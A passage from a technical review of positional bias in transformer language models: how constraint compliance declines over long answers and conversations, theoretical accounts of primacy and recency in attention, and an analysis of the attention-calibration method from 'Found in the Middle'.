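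Conversations make the causes hard to separate in another way, because an early constraint gets further from the answer with every turn. In MMMT-IF, one of two such tests Kutomanov reviews, compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the twentieth, but the user kept adding requirements, so the number of constraints rose too. The other, SEQUOR, tested a single constraint over 50 turns, and compliance fell by more than 11 percent. That is about as large as the error of its judge model, which wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of correct answers. More informatively, replacing the constraint partway through a conversation brought compliance back to its initial level. The conversation was no shorter at that point, so the fall probably had more to do with the constraint's age than with the conversation's total length.

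An old constraint may also fail because the model treats it as expired. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) put the same request for brevity in either the first or the second turn of a conversation. Replies were nearly three times as long when the request was in the first turn, at 509 characters against 175 for Llama-3.1-8B and 797 against 276 for Qwen3-4B. Both models are small. A request to be brief can also reasonably be read as applying only to the next reply, so a test of whether distance weakens a constraint needs one that clearly applies to the whole conversation.

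### Adding a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested the effect of workload with prompts so short that a constraint's depth could hardly matter. Mittal took 90 prompts from the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, six for each of 15 types of constraint. A typical prompt was to write an essay in capital letters. Mittal added a second task after each prompt, introduced by "Additionally, please also complete the following", and used a program to check whether the complete answer still met the constraint. The table gives compliance rates, with token counts averaged over the three models.

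| Second task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 538 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 98 | 558 | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 166 | 610 | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 139 | 624 | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 282 | 977 | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 393 | 1,150 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
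| News article to summarise | 892 | 629 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The paper summarises the loss as 2 to 21 percent, though in its table the loss ranges from about 1 to 19 percentage points. Prompt length does not explain the differences. The news article made the longest prompts, but it caused a smaller loss than five maths problems, which used less than half as many tokens. The largest losses came with the longest answers. But two of the models did better with three problems than with one, and the results for five problems are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 80 percent for o4-mini.

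The type of constraint made a large difference. When Mittal added one maths problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points, and bans on particular words were followed as often as before or more. Each type had only six prompts, so these figures are rough. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) similarly reports that an instruction's content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did.

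Mittal explains the difference by analogy with human prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The model can apply a ban on commas at every token, but it has only one chance to add a closing phrase, hundreds of tokens after reading the instruction, when the text of the second task dominates the context.

At least some of what Mittal calls forgetting is a disagreement about how much of the answer a constraint covers. In one example, the user asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below. The checker counted this as a failure, although the model had evidently remembered the instruction. Mittal sorted 187 failures by hand, all from answers that got the second task right. Judging by the paper's category descriptions,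 in 169 of them the model either kept the constraint in one part of the answer and broke it in another, or put a required ending before the end of the answer.

This would also help explain why closing phrases suffer most, because a second task at the end of the prompt naturally produces text after the closing phrase. Bans on particular words may look strong because the second task barely tests them, since a solution to a maths problem is unlikely to contain the forbidden word anyway.

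Other failures do look like lapses. One prompt included the instruction "Do not use commas in your response", which plainly covers the whole answer. DeepSeek avoided commas while rewriting a sentence but used two in the arithmetic that followed. Mittal also found that making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder at the end restored compliance to 90 to 100 percent.

The effect was larger when prompts had several constraints. o4-mini met all five constraints in 55 percent of answers when the prompt had no maths problems, and in 32.5 percent when it had three. Llama's rate fell from 95 to 75 percent, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65 percent. These figures come from a single run with ten prompts per condition, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025.

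### Applying rules through a long answer

Kutomanov's experiment measures the effect of a long answer in much more detail, though only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. Each prompt starts with a list of word substitutions, such as "lake -> stone", and then gives the text that the model has to copy with those substitutions. The texts had 20 to 10,240 words, and the lists had 1 to 256 rules. Over 2,958 requests, the model had 642,430 words to replace.

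The results are in logits. If a model makes a replacement correctly with probability π, the odds are π/(1 − π), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale different losses can be added up. For a text of *v* words and the word at place *s* in the answer, the fitted law is approximately:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \approx 18.8 + \min\{\mu(v),\ 17.4 - 2.67\log_2 s\} - \text{losses from the rules}$$

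The term μ(*v*) is the limit set by text length. It is zero up to about 274 words and then falls by 1.60 with every doubling of the text. The second term in the brackets is the limit set by distance into the answer, and it falls by 2.67 with every doubling of *s*. (The full law rounds off the corner where one limit takes over from the other.)

A loss of 2.67 logits divides the odds by about 14. If the model gets 99 percent of replacements right at word 1,000, the odds are 99 to 1. At word 2,000 they are about 6.9 to 1, or 87 percent, and at word 4,000 about 0.47 to 1, or 32 percent. The same loss barely changes accuracy when the starting logit is very high, which is why accuracy stays high for a long time and then falls quickly. Kutomanov estimates that, under the easiest conditions, the model gets 95 percent of replacements correct up to about word 3,300.

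Because the formula takes a minimum, the two losses are not added together. A long text lowers accuracy from the first line, but deep in the answer only the distance matters, so accuracy at word 2,000 is about the same in a text of 3,000 words as in one of 10,000.

The share of words that need replacing has a large effect of its own. With eight rules and a text of only eight distinct words, every word needed replacing, and the model got about half of the replacements right. With the same number of rules and 64 distinct words, it got nearly all of them right, although the text was longer. In the fitted law, going from very sparse replacements to replacing every word lowers accuracy by about 9.4 logits, while each doubling of the number of rules lowers it by only 0.43.

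The law for rule number, a rule's rank in the list, shows primacy:

$$\text{loss at rule } r = 0.041\,(r^{0.74} - 1)$$

The first eight rules lose almost nothing, and rules 65 to 128 lose about one logit compared with the first. A one-logit loss would take a rule that the model applies 95 percent of the time in first place down to about 87 percent. Kutomanov reports no recovery towards the end of the list, even though the last rules are closest to the text. This is weaker evidence against a dip in the middle than it seems, because the analysis groups rules into ranges that double in width. In a list of 128 rules, the last group runs from just past the middle to the end, so its average could hide a dip followed by a recovery.

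Kutomanov suggests that accuracy falls along the answer because it becomes harder for the model to refer back to the rule list as the list gets further away, but offers this only as a hypothesis. The rules are always at the start of the prompt, so distance from the rules increases with position in the answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Accuracy may also fall because the model loses track of the text. In 995 of the 2,958 requests, it skipped or merged lines or stopped early, and the scoring counts every replacement after that point as wrong.

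Newer models show a similar decline in a more realistic task. In the study of configuration files, the odds that Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment were 5.6 percent lower with each additional function it wrote in a session. At that rate, a model that includes the comment 70 percent of the time would include it about 57 percent of the time ten functions later. The direction was the same for Opus 4.6 and in a second software project. The author had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis.

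The decline depended on what the model was writing, so distance from the rule cannot be the only cause. When the model built an analytics dashboard, compliance in components (reusable parts of a page) fell from 98 percent in the first three functions of a session to 66 percent in the next twelve, and then to 14 percent. Compliance stayed high to the end of the session in the files that define whole pages and layouts.

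## Why do transformers give the middle of a prompt less attention?

The causal mask favours the start of a prompt, and residual connections favour its very last token. Position encoding and training can strengthen, spread or cancel these advantages, which is probably why some models have a U-shaped curve over documents and others do not. The papers behind these explanations study ordinary text, lists of words and sets of documents, but none of them tests a constraint.

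Most of these explanations also account for influence rather than attention weights. An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. A token's influence is how much the last token's vector after the final layer depends on it. The model predicts the next token from that vector. A token can have a large influence even if no head gives it much weight.

### The causal mask favours early tokens

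Take a prompt of four tokens and a network in which every token divides its attention evenly between itself and the tokens before it. Row *i* of the matrix *M* holds the attention weights of token *i*:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last token has drawn a quarter of its content from each token, so no position has an advantage. In the second layer it again takes a quarter from each, but the vectors it draws on are now mixtures. The first token makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth:

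$$(M^2)_{4,1} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.52$$

The second token is missing from the first vector, so its influence is a quarter of the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.27. The third token gets 0.15 and the fourth 0.06. Although the last token attends evenly in both layers, the first token has about eight times the influence of the last.

Earlier text has an advantage because more tokens come after it to relay its information. In the shop's original prompt, 5,640 tokens come after rule eight, and each can take in some information from the rule and pass it on. If the rules come after the manual, only 240 tokens can do so.

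Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. In a network that consists only of causal attention layers, the influence of token *j* after *t* layers is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. For every token except the first, this shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token eventually has all the influence. The proof needs the network's weights to stay within bounds. It also relies on the softmax, which never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero and so never closes a path back to the start. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but does not stop it.

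The same paper trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more, whichever position encoding they used. But large models with dozens of layers do not depend on their first token alone, partly because of a part of the transformer that the proof leaves out.

### Residual connections favour the last token

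In a real transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector that came in. This is a residual connection, and it lets a token's own content pass upwards without going through attention. If each layer keeps one half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, the matrix for one layer is

$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}M, \qquad N^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}I + \tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{4}M^2$$

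where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. The last token's row after two layers is then a weighted sum of three rows:

| | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer mixes (weight 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One layer mixes (weight 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both layers mix (weight 1/4) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total influence | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

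The result is a U shape, but its right side is only one token wide. The third token, just before the last, has the least influence. In a chat prompt, the last token is usually part of the formatting that opens the model's turn, so a constraint in the final sentence would not get this advantage.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extends this calculation to any length and depth. The theory describes a network before training, when queries and keys are random and attention is therefore nearly even. It leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer, which work on one token at a time, and assumes the same mixing share in every layer. Chowdhury measured how strongly the output of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model responds to each of 2,048 input tokens. The measured and theoretical curves had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference.

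That correlation is mainly evidence for the advantage of early tokens. It compares the order of 2,048 positions, and a curve that fell all the way to the end would differ from the predicted one in the rank of a single token, so the correlation would be almost the same. Chowdhury also describes a "dead zone" in the middle that deepens factorially with the number of layers, but that formula applies to a network without residual connections. In the measurements, the highest point was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times after. The trained model's advantage at the end was also much wider, covering the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens.

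The U also depends on how much each layer mixes. With 24 layers and a mixing share of one half, the first of the four tokens would have 99.7 percent of the influence, and the U would disappear. With a share of one tenth, the influences would be 0.54, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.15, so the last token would again have more influence than the third.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimate each layer's mixing share in a trained model by comparing the size of the attention output with the size of the vector it is added to. They prove that the causal mask moves influence towards the start with every layer. Less mixing and a position encoding that favours recent tokens both move it towards the end. The proofs assume that, on average, later tokens attend to later parts of the text than earlier tokens do, which was very nearly true in the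 models they checked.

The theory was tested on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, mostly with 256 tokens at a time. An input token's influence was measured by how much a small change to it changed the probability of the predicted next token. The error of a predicted profile was the average distance its influence would have to move along the text to match the measured profile, as a share of the text's length. This error was 0.62 when the theory left out residual connections and 0.09 when it used the estimated mixing shares, or about 158 and 23 tokens in a 256-token text.

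The error falls so much partly because it starts high. A prediction that puts nearly all the influence on the first token has an error of 0.62 when the measured influence lies, on average, 62 percent of the way through the text. By the same arithmetic, a flat profile would have an error of at least 0.12, and probably more because the measured profiles are not flat. At 256 tokens, a fixed mixing share of one half did almost as badly as the first-token prediction, with an error of 0.60. At 2,048 tokens, it came close to the estimated shares in two of the ten models.

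In a second, more convincing test, Herasimchyk and colleagues made the attention output 20 percent weaker or stronger in six trained models and predicted how influence on the first and last 26 tokens would change. They predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

Chowdhury objects that mixing shares taken from trained models cannot show what the architecture does on its own. That is fair, but the untrained network explains only the one-token advantage at the end, and the wider advantage is more relevant to prompts. Chowdhury's claim that the effect is a "structural inevitability" is also too strong, because the architecture does not have to produce a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions and in which the middle token has 84 percent of the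 influence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) also concludes, using different mathematics, that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone force a U shape.

### Rotary encoding weakens distant tokens

One possible source of a wider advantage at the end is the way models encode position. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For a pair that pointed in the same direction before the rotation:

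$$q_i \cdot k_j = |q_i|\,|k_j|\cos\bigl((i-j)\,\theta\bigr)$$

The angle per token, θ, differs from pair to pair. Fast pairs turn full circle every few tokens, so they cannot produce a steady decline over a long text. The slowest pair in a common design turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Its cosine is still above 0.999 over 240 tokens, but falls to 0.85 over the 5,640 tokens between rule eight and the answer. If this pair alone determined a score of 5, the more distant rule would receive a little under half the attention of the nearer one.

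This effect is weaker in some newer models. The Qwen2 model in Chowdhury's experiments rotates its slowest pair roughly 100 times more slowly, so the loss over 5,640 tokens would be negligible.

Distance decay by itself produces only recency, with the start of the prompt worst off. Wu and colleagues combine it with the causal mask, and the result is still not a U. Their clearest formula is for ALiBi, a simpler encoding that subtracts a penalty *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. After *t* layers, influence is greatest at a distance of about

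$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, influence peaks about 228 tokens back and declines on both sides. More layers move the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a larger penalty moves it towards the end. The result for rotary encoding has the same form, but it depends on the assumption that the model uses only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions.

Changing the position signal in trained models changes their bias. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) reports an experiment in which Llama and GPT-J classified texts after seeing a few examples. Reducing the positional part of the attention score in selected heads made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples. The standard deviation across orders fell in all ten comparisons, in one case from 0.30 to 0.18.

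*Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* (Zehle and Aßenmacher, 2026) repeated the document test with 100 passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 27.5 percent of questions correctly when the right passage came first and 44.5 percent when it came last. Adding 10,000 to the position numbers of everything in the second half, including the question, raised its accuracy to between 50 and 53 percent wherever the passage was.

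Simple distance decay predicts the opposite for the early passages, because the change put them 10,000 positions further from the question. Rotary encoding evidently contributes to Llama's recency bias, but in a more complicated way than distance decay. The same change had little effect on Qwen-2.5-14B, which had scored 57 percent at both ends and 51 to 53 percent in between. Both models have a causal mask, residual connections and rotary encoding, so these shared parts alone cannot explain why one has a recency bias and the other a shallow dip.

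### Attention sinks take weight from everything else

In many heads, the first token of the input receives most of the attention although it carries little information. A common explanation for these attention sinks is that the weights must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible to every other token.

Wu and colleagues link attention sinks to the paths information can take between tokens. They call a token a centre node if its content can reach every other token, directly or through others. With a causal mask, only the first token is a centre node. This fits two findings they cite from earlier work. When each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text instead of moving to the start of each window. When all tokens could attend to a whole prefix, every token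 in the prefix became a sink.

Chowdhury also claims that the causal mask is the true origin of sinks. The calculation cannot establish that, because it assumes even attention in every layer, so no token receives unusually large weights. It explains why early tokens gain influence over many layers, but not why a single head gives most of its attention to one token.

If a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, the other 5,999 tokens of the shop's prompt share the remaining 20 percent. Rule eight loses attention whether it is near the start, in the middle or at the end. This attention sink can raise the start of an attention curve without helping any rule that begins a few tokens later.

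### Training can produce the curve or remove it

Training data may favour some positions too. The next word often depends on the last few sentences, while other tasks need information from anywhere in the input. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether these two demands are enough to produce a U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

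In the first task, free recall, the model had to return the whole list in any order. In the second, running span, it had to return only the last *n* words, with *n* chosen at random from 1 to 7. If each value of *n* is equally likely, the final word is in every correct answer, while the seventh word from the end is in only one in seven.

Free recall produced primacy mainly in the order of the answers. The models recalled nearly every word at every position, and they usually started with the first word and continued in order, even though the training answers were shuffled. Running span produced recency. With both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models did best on words at the start and end of the list. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began its answers from either end. When the task was to fill in a missing stretch of a sequence, the Llama model's U-shaped curve was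 again much shallower than GPT-2's.

To find the source of primacy, Salvatore and colleagues gave the free-recall task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend in both directions, had a flat curve and was about equally likely to start recalling from anywhere in the list. This suggests that primacy comes from processing text in one direction, as causal attention does. But the two networks differ in more than direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

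They also disrupted the attention layers that contained strong sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, and the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped recall curve in the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. Sinks therefore seem to matter for recall across a whole list, but disrupting entire layers also affects whatever else those layers do.

Wu and colleagues found that training data plays a similar role. Their small networks had a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the training answers were concentrated in the first and last positions, not when they were spread evenly. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favor the first position but not the last.

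### Do these theories predict anything about constraints?

The accounts differ most clearly on what training can change. Chowdhury reports a U-shaped influence curve in untrained GPT-2 models and argues that standard training does not remove it. Yet Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 models that recalled nearly every word of a list, including those in the middle. Weaker influence from the middle need not reduce accuracy there if the training task rewards using every position.

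Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both acknowledge that their measures of influence do not measure task performance. Influence and performance probably differ more for constraints, because following a rule depends on content, and both theories remove or average out the effect of content to isolate position. The rule "Never quote a price" could have almost no influence on most of a reply and still work perfectly, as long as it has enough influence when the model might write a price.

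The influence theories also describe the prediction of a single token, but a constraint may have to hold for hundreds of tokens. As the answer grows, the rules get further from the end of the text. If the shop puts its rules after the manual, rule eight starts at a depth of 96 percent. After an answer of 1,000 tokens, its depth is 82 percent, which is outside the last 10 to 15 percent that had an advantage in Chowdhury's trained model. A rule near the start would stay near the start, so if influence governed compliance, late rules should lose their advantage during a long answer while early rules keep theirs. The prediction about early rules already looks doubtful, because compliance fell over long answers both in Kutomanov's word substitutions and in the study of configuration files, where the rules were near the start.

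The account based on training demands is easier to extend to constraints. Developers train chat models to obey system prompts, which come at the start of the input and often contain many rules. This training could teach a model to use every rule in such a list, even if the model still has a U-shaped curve over documents. That would fit the flat results for the 250-line file and for short shuffled lists, but it is a guess, because none of these papers trained a model on instructions in different positions.

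## How does calibration subtract positional bias from attention?

Developers cannot easily change a finished model's causal mask or training, but if they run the model themselves, they can alter its attention weights during inference. Attention calibration estimates how much attention each position attracts regardless of its content, then subtracts that amount. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) developed the method for sets of documents. On two small models, it raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points when the relevant document was in the middle, but accuracy still depended heavily on position. None of their experiments measured compliance with a constraint.

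Another paper with the main title *Found in the Middle*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), changes the position encoding instead of calibrating attention. A different Hsieh led the team behind RULER, a 2024 benchmark for long inputs.

### The attention curve over documents

Hsieh and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' document test with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that accepts up to 16,000 tokens of input. Each prompt had 20 documents, with the question both before and after them. The analysis covers questions that the model got wrong when the right document was in tenth place.

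Many of the wrong answers drew on the first document. The experiment measured this by comparing each answer with each document using TF-IDF, which gives a high score when two texts share words that are rare elsewhere. The answers still depended strongly on the first document after the distractors were shuffled, so the dependence was not just due to their usual order, which puts the most relevant one first.

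The attention weights had a similar pattern. For the document at position *k*, with *N* tokens, the measure is the average weight that its tokens receive when the model predicts the first token of its answer:

$$\text{Attn}(k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} a_{k,i}$$

Averaging attention over each document's tokens keeps long ones from scoring higher just for their length. The published curve, which also averages over all layers and heads, is U-shaped and stays that way after the documents are shuffled. Relevance also affects attention, since the tenth position received clearly more when it held the right document than when it held a random one.

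To link attention to the answers, the experiment divided the 20 documents in each prompt into the ten that received the most attention and the ten that received the least, then identified the document that each wrong answer most resembled. That document was in the high-attention half in 526 of 712 cases (74 percent). If attention were unrelated to which document the model used, the figure would be about 50 percent.

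This is only a correlation. Another factor could make a document both attract attention and influence the answer, and Hsieh and colleagues note that attention weights do not necessarily cause the model's output. Changing the weights is a more direct test, but it requires a way to separate the effect of position from that of relevance.

### Attention as relevance plus position

The method starts from the assumption that a document's attention rises with its relevance and with the pull of its position. That has two testable consequences, which Hsieh and colleagues checked on 100 questions with 20 documents each:

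- If one document receives more attention at position *k* than at position *l*, any other document should too. This held for 83 percent of the pairs.
- If one document receives more attention than another at position *k*, it should also receive more at position *l*. This held for 72 percent of the pairs.

Random guessing would be right half the time. The second figure means that moving two documents to a different position reversed their order in 28 percent of cases. Many of those reversals are probably noise, because most of the documents are distractors of similar relevance.

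The method then assumes the simplest formula that fits, in which the two parts add up:

$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

Hsieh and colleagues model the attention that document *x* receives at position *k* as the sum of the document's relevance, the position's bias and noise ε. If this is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be the same at every position. They compared these differences across positions and found a rank correlation of 0.76. A multiplicative version, with the logarithm of attention as the sum, gave 0.75.

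The first figure is weaker support for addition than it looks, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the differences. Suppose the first position multiplies attention by four compared with the middle. Three pairs of documents that differ by 1, 2 and 5 units in the middle would then differ by 4, 8 and 20 units at the start. This contradicts the additive formula, which predicts the same differences at both positions, but the rank correlation is still 1 because the order hasn't changed.

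There is some reason to expect multiplication, because the softmax works with exponentials, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$e^{\text{content} + \text{position}} = e^{\text{content}} \times e^{\text{position}}$$

A position encoding that adds a fixed amount to a score, as ALiBi does, therefore multiplies the attention weight by a fixed factor before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Averaging over many heads and layers makes this relationship less exact, so neither formula will be exactly right for the averages.

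### Subtracting a dummy document

To estimate the positional part, the method places the same dummy document at each position and measures its attention:

$$\text{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k) = \text{rel}(\text{dummy}) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon'$$

Subtracting this from the attention on the real document at the same position cancels the bias:

$$\text{Attn}(x, k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k) = \text{rel}(x) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy}) + (\varepsilon - \varepsilon')$$

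The left side is the calibrated attention. The dummy's relevance is unknown, but it is the same for every document, so it cannot change their ranking. The noise does not cancel, and if the two noise terms are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either one.

Calibrated attention was first used to rank documents, without changing how the model generates text. The table shows each method's Recall@3 (how often it ranked the right document in its top three) when that document was in the middle of the prompt. The model was again Vicuna-7B.

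| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| How likely the model finds the question, given the document | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Ordinary attention found the right document barely more often than a random choice. After the subtraction, the same model's attention found it more often than either of the other methods. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that models may be able to locate relevant text in the middle, but that positional bias obscures the signal in their attention.

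In this test, however, the right document was always in the middle, so a method that favoured the middle too much would also score well. Always picking three documents around the middle would give a perfect result. The paper doesn't report Recall@3 when the right document is at the start or end, which would show whether the subtraction goes too far.

### Rescaling the weights

To change the answers, the method has to put the calibrated values back into the model. Write *r* for the calibrated attention of each document. A softmax with temperature *t* turns these values into shares, and every token's weight is then scaled to fit its document's share:

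$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/t)}{\sum_m \exp(r_m/t)}, \qquad a'_{k,i} = a_{k,i} \times \frac{\alpha_k}{\text{Attn}(k)} \times C$$

The constant *C* keeps the total attention on the documents at its original level. All tokens in a document get the same factor, so their weights relative to each other don't change. The dummy's unknown relevance has no effect here either, because adding the same number to every *r* multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged.

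Suppose a prompt has three documents of 100 tokens each, with the relevant one in the middle. The attention values in this invented example are in thousandths per token:

| | First document | Middle document | Last document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed attention | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Attention on the dummy | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Divided by a temperature of 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
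| Exponential | 1.49 | 7.39 | 1.22 |
| Share | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| New attention | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The middle document received the least attention at first, but its attention exceeded the dummy's by the most. After calibration, its tokens have 3.3 times their previous weight, while the first document's tokens have about a third of their previous weight. The total is still 1.13 thousandths, apart from rounding.

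The temperature sets how unequal the shares are. All of the published experiments use 0.05 thousandths, or 0.00005. At 0.5 thousandths, ten times higher, the three documents would get 32, 37 and 31 percent. At 0.01 thousandths, the middle document would get more than 99.9 percent. Hsieh and colleagues found the results robust to the choice of temperature.

So the method both corrects the ranking of the documents and concentrates attention on the top-ranked one. Concentrating attention without correcting the ranking would leave documents in the middle with even less attention. If the same softmax were applied to the observed values in the first row, the first document would get 96 percent of the attention and the relevant one less than 1 percent.

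The two models in the main experiments, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B, each have 32 layers with 32 heads. According to the paper's appendix, the method changed all heads in the last 16 layers, because changing early layers could make the generated text unstable. The published formulas have no index for layer or head, so anyone who reimplements the method must decide whether to estimate one bias curve for the whole model or one for each head.

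### Did the answers improve?

Hsieh and colleagues tested calibration on Liu and colleagues' set of Google questions from NaturalQuestions and on SynthWiki. SynthWiki has 990 questions about fictional people, with documents written by GPT-4, so that a model cannot answer from memory. The table shows accuracy before and after calibration. "Middle" means the fifth of 10 documents or the tenth of 20.

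| Questions | Model | Documents | Right document first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Vicuna | 10 | 74.4 → 70.8% | 54.8 → 62.6% | 52.0 → 55.8% |
| NaturalQuestions | Vicuna | 20 | 71.9 → 66.4% | 47.3 → 56.2% | 50.7 → 51.8% |
| NaturalQuestions | Tulu | 10 | 70.5 → 71.5% | 48.8 → 57.1% | 49.3 → 63.5% |
| NaturalQuestions | Tulu | 20 | 56.9 → 57.2% | 35.3 → 43.1% | 46.6 → 61.5% |
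| SynthWiki | Vicuna | 10 | 65.2 → 68.6% | 48.7 → 53.8% | 68.6 → 74.1% |
| SynthWiki | Vicuna | 20 | 53.7 → 57.8% | 43.6 → 51.2% | 60.2 → 68.8% |
| SynthWiki | Tulu | 10 | 92.2 → 92.9% | 81.5 → 87.8% | 94.3 → 95.3% |
| SynthWiki | Tulu | 20 | 80.4 → 82.2% | 60.3 → 75.2% | 95.8 → 96.1% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The text of the paper puts the gains for middle documents at 6 to 15 points, while its table gives 5.2 to 14.9. All eight are large enough to take seriously. Seven of the other gains are under two points and could be chance. (The abstract that Hsieh and colleagues published with the conference version gives a maximum gain of 10 points instead of the preprint's 15. The table supports the larger figure.)

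However, the method raised overall accuracy more than it evened out accuracy across positions. In an average setting, the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 21.9 to 16.1 points, so about three quarters of it remained. In both Vicuna tests on SynthWiki, the gap grew slightly because accuracy improved more at the last position than in the middle.

The gains outside the middle also suggest that removing bias doesn't explain the whole improvement. Accuracy at the best position rose in six of the eight settings, by as much as 8.6 points for Vicuna on SynthWiki with 20 documents, whereas removing bias alone should lower accuracy at the position the bias had favoured most. Accuracy probably rose there because the rescaling concentrates attention on one or a few documents, which helps wherever the right one is. The paper compares the full method only with ordinary attention, so we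 can't tell how much of the gain for middle documents comes from each step. A useful control would concentrate attention in the same way but use a different estimate of relevance, such as the likelihood of the question.

Attention sorting, a simpler method, often did just as well. It repeatedly reorders the documents by the ordinary attention they receive, without changing the weights. Averaged over the three positions, it beat calibration in five of the eight settings. The largest difference was for Tulu on SynthWiki with 20 documents, where sorting reached 94.2 percent and calibration 84.5 percent. Calibration did better for Tulu on NaturalQuestions, by 3 points with 10 documents and 9 points with 20.

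Hsieh and colleagues also combined calibration with a reordering method that ranks documents by the likelihood of the question. Adding calibration raised accuracy in all eight settings, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. But for Tulu on NaturalQuestions, calibration worked better without reordering (with 20 documents, accuracy was 53.9 percent without it and 47.3 percent with it).

### Does subtraction remove all the bias?

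If position multiplies attention, subtracting the dummy leaves some of the bias in place. Write *b* for the factor that belongs to a position:

$$b_k\,\text{rel}(x) - b_k\,\text{rel}(\text{dummy}) = b_k\,\bigl(\text{rel}(x) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy})\bigr)$$

The difference is still proportional to *b*, so a relevant document at a favoured position gets a larger calibrated value than an equally relevant one in the middle. Dividing by the dummy's attention would remove *b*.

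Subtraction and division can rank documents differently. Suppose the observed attention on the first document in the invented example were 0.65 instead of 0.52. Subtraction would now rank the first document highest, because its attention exceeds the dummy's by 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the middle document. Division would rank the middle document highest, because it gets 1.67 times the dummy's attention, compared with 1.30 times for the first. Leftover bias of this kind could explain the accuracy gaps that remained after calibration, but so could several other factors, including the 16 layers that the method doesn't adjust.

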